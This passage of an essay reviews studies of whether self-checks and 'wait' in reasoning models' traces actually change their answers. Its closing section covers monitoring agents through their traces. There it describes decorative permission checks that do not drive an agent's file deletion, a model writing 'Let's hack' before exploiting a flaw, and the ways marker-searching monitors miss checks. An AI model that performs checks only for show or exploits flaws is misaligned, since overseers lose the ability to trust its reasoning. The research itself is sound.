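In one printed example, Nemotron3-Nano, a smaller NVIDIA model, runs a check after simplifying a trigonometric expression to $\cot x$. Corrupting the check changed the model's confidence by less than one part in a hundred billion, whether or not the earlier steps were intact. But the earlier working already ended in "$=\cot x$", which contains no numbers, and the researchers corrupt earlier steps only by changing numbers. The model could presumably still read the answer from the corrupted working, so this example is little evidence of whether it had computed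 the check.

In a more convincing example, the model works out the side of an octagon as about 4.142 inches and gives the answer 4.14. It then writes, "Wait, but let me compute $10\sqrt2-10$ more accurately", and gets 4.14 again. Every step of this check scores below 0.005, and here the corruption can change the earlier answer. Even so, the scores could be low because the model relies on the corrupted working over the check, or because it can get 4.14 from the question without either.

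The test is also badly suited to changes of method. If a sentence contains no numbers, such as "Wait, I can factor this instead", the researchers delete it and ask for an answer at once. The model hasn't done any factoring yet, so its answer will probably be the same with or without the sentence. If the sentence does contain numbers, the researchers change them by 1, 2 or 3, which leaves the new method in place. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their score is "greedy" and may miss some of the ways a step affects the answer.

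Small changes in probability can be misleading too. If a step near the start of a trace raises the model's confidence in the answer 15 from 0.1% to 0.5% in both versions of the test, the step scores 0.004 and counts as decorative, even though it raises the log-odds by 1.6.

Conversely, a step can score high without containing any reasoning. When the earlier working is corrupted and the latest step reads "so the answer is 15", the model may simply copy 15. Such copying could partly explain why later steps tend to score higher.

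The score does identify steps that a model can do without. When Zhao and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's traces and gave the model the rest, it kept most of its accuracy on MATH. Its accuracy fell quickly when they deleted the highest-scoring steps instead, though deleting every statement of the answer might have the same effect. They also trained Nemotron3-Nano on 300 pruned traces. It still solved 88% of new MATH problems, and its traces shrank by a third, from 732 tokens to 488. The abstract reports a 66% reduction, but that is about the share of tokens that remained.

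Zhao and colleagues use "aha moment," the term in their paper's title, to mean that a model starts verifying its own solution. Checking an answer of 15 a second time is quite different from realizing that the problem can be factored. Their results show that a check can have no effect on the final answer, but not how often the same is true of a new idea.

### Making a model use a check it had ignored

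Zhao and colleagues also found a way to change whether a model uses a step. They averaged the hidden states at the ends of steps that scored at least 0.9 and subtracted the average for steps that scored zero. They then added the difference to the hidden state of every token in a chosen step.

The most interesting test used cases where the earlier working was wrong, the model had written a correct check that scored below 0.005, and its forced answer was still wrong. Steering the hidden states of the check led the model to the right answer in up to about 51% of these cases. So the model could have used its own correct check but normally didn't.

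Some of that 51% may come from disturbing the model at all, rather than from the specific direction used. The researchers had selected cases where the model failed without steering, and the figure is for the layer that worked best. In a related test, they tried to make models ignore a misleading step. At the best layer, random vectors of the same size corrected 21% to 77% of the wrong answers. The direction from the scores corrected more in every case, by 6 to 39 percentage points.

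The clearest evidence comes from steering models towards a corrupted step that they had been ignoring. On competition problems, this made the distilled 7-billion-parameter model switch to a wrong answer in 55% of cases, compared with 4% for a random vector. The steering direction seems to control how much this model relies on a step, but it had a much weaker effect on a distilled Llama model (17.6% against 3.5%).

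### Letting the model continue

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, found a larger role for expressions of doubt. They cut a trace just after a sentence and let the model continue 100 times, then did the same from just before the sentence. In the second set, the model often writes much the same sentence again, so they kept only the continuations that began with a sentence of different meaning. If $p(a)$ is the share of continuations that reach answer $a$ with the original sentence, and $q(a)$ is the share with a different one, the sentence's importance is

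$$\sum_a q(a)\log\frac{q(a)}{p(a)}.$$

This is zero when the sentence makes no difference to the final answers.

The researchers used a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 and ten problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, they took one correct and one incorrect trace. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed uncertainty consistently had more influence than those that recalled facts or did calculations. The uncertainty group, about 14% of all sentences, includes backtracking such as "Wait, I made a mistake earlier". When they used forced answering instead, calculations appeared to have the most influence.

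For example, in one trace the model is asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model first works toward an answer of 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and the leading zero doesn't count. The model decides to recheck in sentence 12. When it starts converting the number to decimal in sentence 13, the share of continuations that reach 19 jumps. Forced answering misses this jump because the model hasn't done the conversion yet.

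With made-up figures, suppose 80% of continuations reach 19 after sentence 13 and the rest reach 20, whereas only 30% reach 19 when the model writes something else there. The importance is then

$$0.3\log\frac{0.3}{0.8}+0.7\log\frac{0.7}{0.2}\approx 0.58.$$

If the model would answer 20 whether it was forced to stop before or after sentence 13, that sentence's True-Thinking Score would be about zero.

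Accuracy had been falling steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, so the decision to recheck didn't obviously help until the model had a better method. The model reached 19 at about sentence 41, noted the conflict with 20, and verified its arithmetic. It didn't write that the first answer was wrong because leading zeros don't count until sentence 66. The change of method that led to 19 came 53 sentences before that explanation, but a reader could easily take the explanation as the moment of insight.

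The two teams also studied different parts of the reasoning. Bogdan and colleagues left out everything after the point where more than 98% of continuations gave the same answer, which would exclude most late confirming checks. They also counted self-checks separately from expressions of uncertainty. Zhao and colleagues scored steps throughout the trace, on problems that are easy for many of their models. So it is quite possible that doubts affect the answer before it is settled and that most checks after that don't affect it.

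Resampling can also miss a sentence's effect, because replacing the sentence won't change the final answers if the model would have started the same recheck a little later anyway. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge this problem and describe their work as preliminary, since the main results are based on 20 traces from one model.

These experiments replaced whole sentences, so their results don't show whether a marker such as "Wait" matters on its own. Replacing "Wait, I made a mistake earlier" removes the doubt as well as the word "Wait".

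### Adding "wait"

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) made the best-known attempt to use the word "Wait" as a trigger. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 reasoning traces. Whenever it tried to stop reasoning, they could block the stop and add "Wait". In one example, the model counted two r's in "raspberry", then recounted after the added "Wait" and found three. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 50% to 57%, or two more problems out of 30, and levelled off after about six additions.

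They also compared "Wait" with other words, and with simply preventing the model from stopping:

| Two stops blocked, then | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stops blocked | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| Nothing added | 50.0% | 90.2% | 55.1% |
| "Alternatively" | 50.0% | 92.2% | 59.6% |
| "Hmm" | 50.0% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| "Wait" | 53.3% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

The advantage of "Wait" on AIME is a single problem. On GPQA-Diamond, all three words worked equally well, and the model got about nine more questions right with any of them than with no added word. A word that reopens the question may help more than just making the model continue, but it doesn't need to be "wait".

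Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, found that the performance of Muennighoff and colleagues' model rose with the fourth "Wait" and fell with the fifth because the model kept switching its answer to the same problem. Wu also added "Wait" after the finished responses of four other models. In repeated runs on AIME 2024, the 32-billion-parameter R1-Distill kept its answer after the first "Wait" 98.9% of the time, and its accuracy stayed at 77.8% after both the first and second additions. The largest gain was 3.3 points, for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 without reasoning training.

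Wu gives an example in which a model has to choose the larger of 9.11 and 9.8. It first picks 9.11. After "Wait", it lines up the decimals and correctly picks 9.8. After another "Wait", it goes back to 9.11. Each pass reads like a careful re-examination, so a reader can't tell from the tone which answer to believe.

*Budget Internalization* (2026) added "Wait" to the output of a model that had learned to reason within a fixed token limit. The model used more tokens, but this didn't restore the usual benefit of longer reasoning. In a model that already reasons at length, adding "wait" seems to produce more text but seldom change the answer. The forced second attempt may have helped d'Aliberti and Ribeiro's small model partly because that model had so many errors left to fix.

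### Banning it

If the word triggers useful checks, blocking it should lower accuracy. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, made it almost impossible for models to write 17 words, including "wait", "hmm", "but", "check" and "verify". They tested three models on three sets of competition problems, with a 32,768-token limit. Traces became 13–31% shorter. Accuracy rose in five of the nine comparisons, by up to 6 points, and fell in the other four, by up to 2.2 points.

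Some of the gains could come from the token limit, since an unfinished trace counted as wrong and shorter traces are more likely to finish. The ban reduced accuracy more when the model had to reason about images. On one set of such problems, Kimi-VL's traces shrank by 60% and its accuracy fell from 34.75% to 27.5%.

The models went on checking their work without the words. In one example, Qwen3-32B factored an equation, noticed that one of the roots didn't satisfy the problem and discarded it. The reasoning itself was much harder to do without. When Wang and colleagues prompted QwQ-32B to skip its reasoning, its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 73.3% to 46.7%, compared with 71.3% under the word ban. (It had a smaller token limit in that test, which may account for part of the drop.)

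Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, banned about 30 reflection markers in two smaller models distilled from R1. The 7-billion-parameter model improved by about two or three points on three of four test sets and lost 1.7 points on school-level word problems. The 1.5-billion-parameter model dropped from 15.1% to 10.1% on AIME 2024. They also tried banning other, equally common words, a useful control that Wang and colleagues lacked. In all eight comparisons, banning those words gave lower accuracy than banning the markers, though sometimes by a tiny margin.

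The 4,096-token limit makes the AIME results hard to interpret. The larger models that Wang and colleagues tested averaged about 13,000 to 15,000 tokens on those problems before the ban, so the limit probably cut off many traces. The banned words also went well beyond markers, including "I", "we", "let" and "using".

*When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026), which proposes a rival method, argues, however, that blocking every reflection word can disrupt reasoning and reduce accuracy. A narrower approach suppresses only the reflections that reaffirm what the model has already concluded. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that this makes traces much shorter but slightly reduces accuracy.

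The trigger account predicts shorter traces, since a model that can't write "wait" should re-examine its work less often. But even if accuracy is the same before and after a ban, the lost text may have had an effect, because the ban may have prevented equal numbers of corrections and mistakes. These experiments also banned "but" and "check" along with "wait", so none of them isolates the effect of "wait".

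### Reading traces to monitor a model

Suppose an agent writes, "Wait, I should make sure I'm allowed to delete these files. Yes, the user asked for a cleanup", and then deletes them. The check may not have affected the decision, in which case the agent would have deleted the files even if it had concluded that it wasn't allowed to. A person monitoring the agent will naturally assume that the check did affect the decision, but the "wait" is weak evidence of this, because models write it both before checks they use and before checks they ignore.

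The proportions found in mathematics may not hold for an agent handling files. Zhao and colleagues found a similar spread of scores on common-sense questions, with a few influential steps and many that hardly mattered, but none of these studies tested decisions about permissions.

A step that reports a decision the model has already made can be informative without influencing the answer. If a model writes "Let's hack" after it has settled on exploiting a flaw, the sentence may be decorative by Zhao and colleagues' measure and still be exactly what a monitor needs to see. Decorative steps are more dangerous when they are reassuring, because a reassuring step is useful only if the model acts on it.

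Monitors that search for markers will also miss checks that don't contain any, as the bans on "wait" show. Having another language model judge the trace isn't a safe alternative, because Kou and colleagues found that an automated judge's labels showed the opposite trend from human labels in how models' revisions changed over training.

A doubt probably deserves more weight if it appears before the model has settled on an answer, because Bogdan and colleagues found large effects there. However, the text alone doesn't show when the model settled. Scalena and colleagues found that a faulty check can change the answer even after that point.

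To find out whether a check mattered, a monitor could edit its conclusion and let the model continue many times. If the agent deletes the files just as often after the conclusion is changed to "No, I don't have permission", the check wasn't preventing unauthorized deletions. This test requires access to the raw trace and the ability to restart the model from an edited version. The companies with the leading commercial models could run it, but outsiders can't while those companies keep the traces private.
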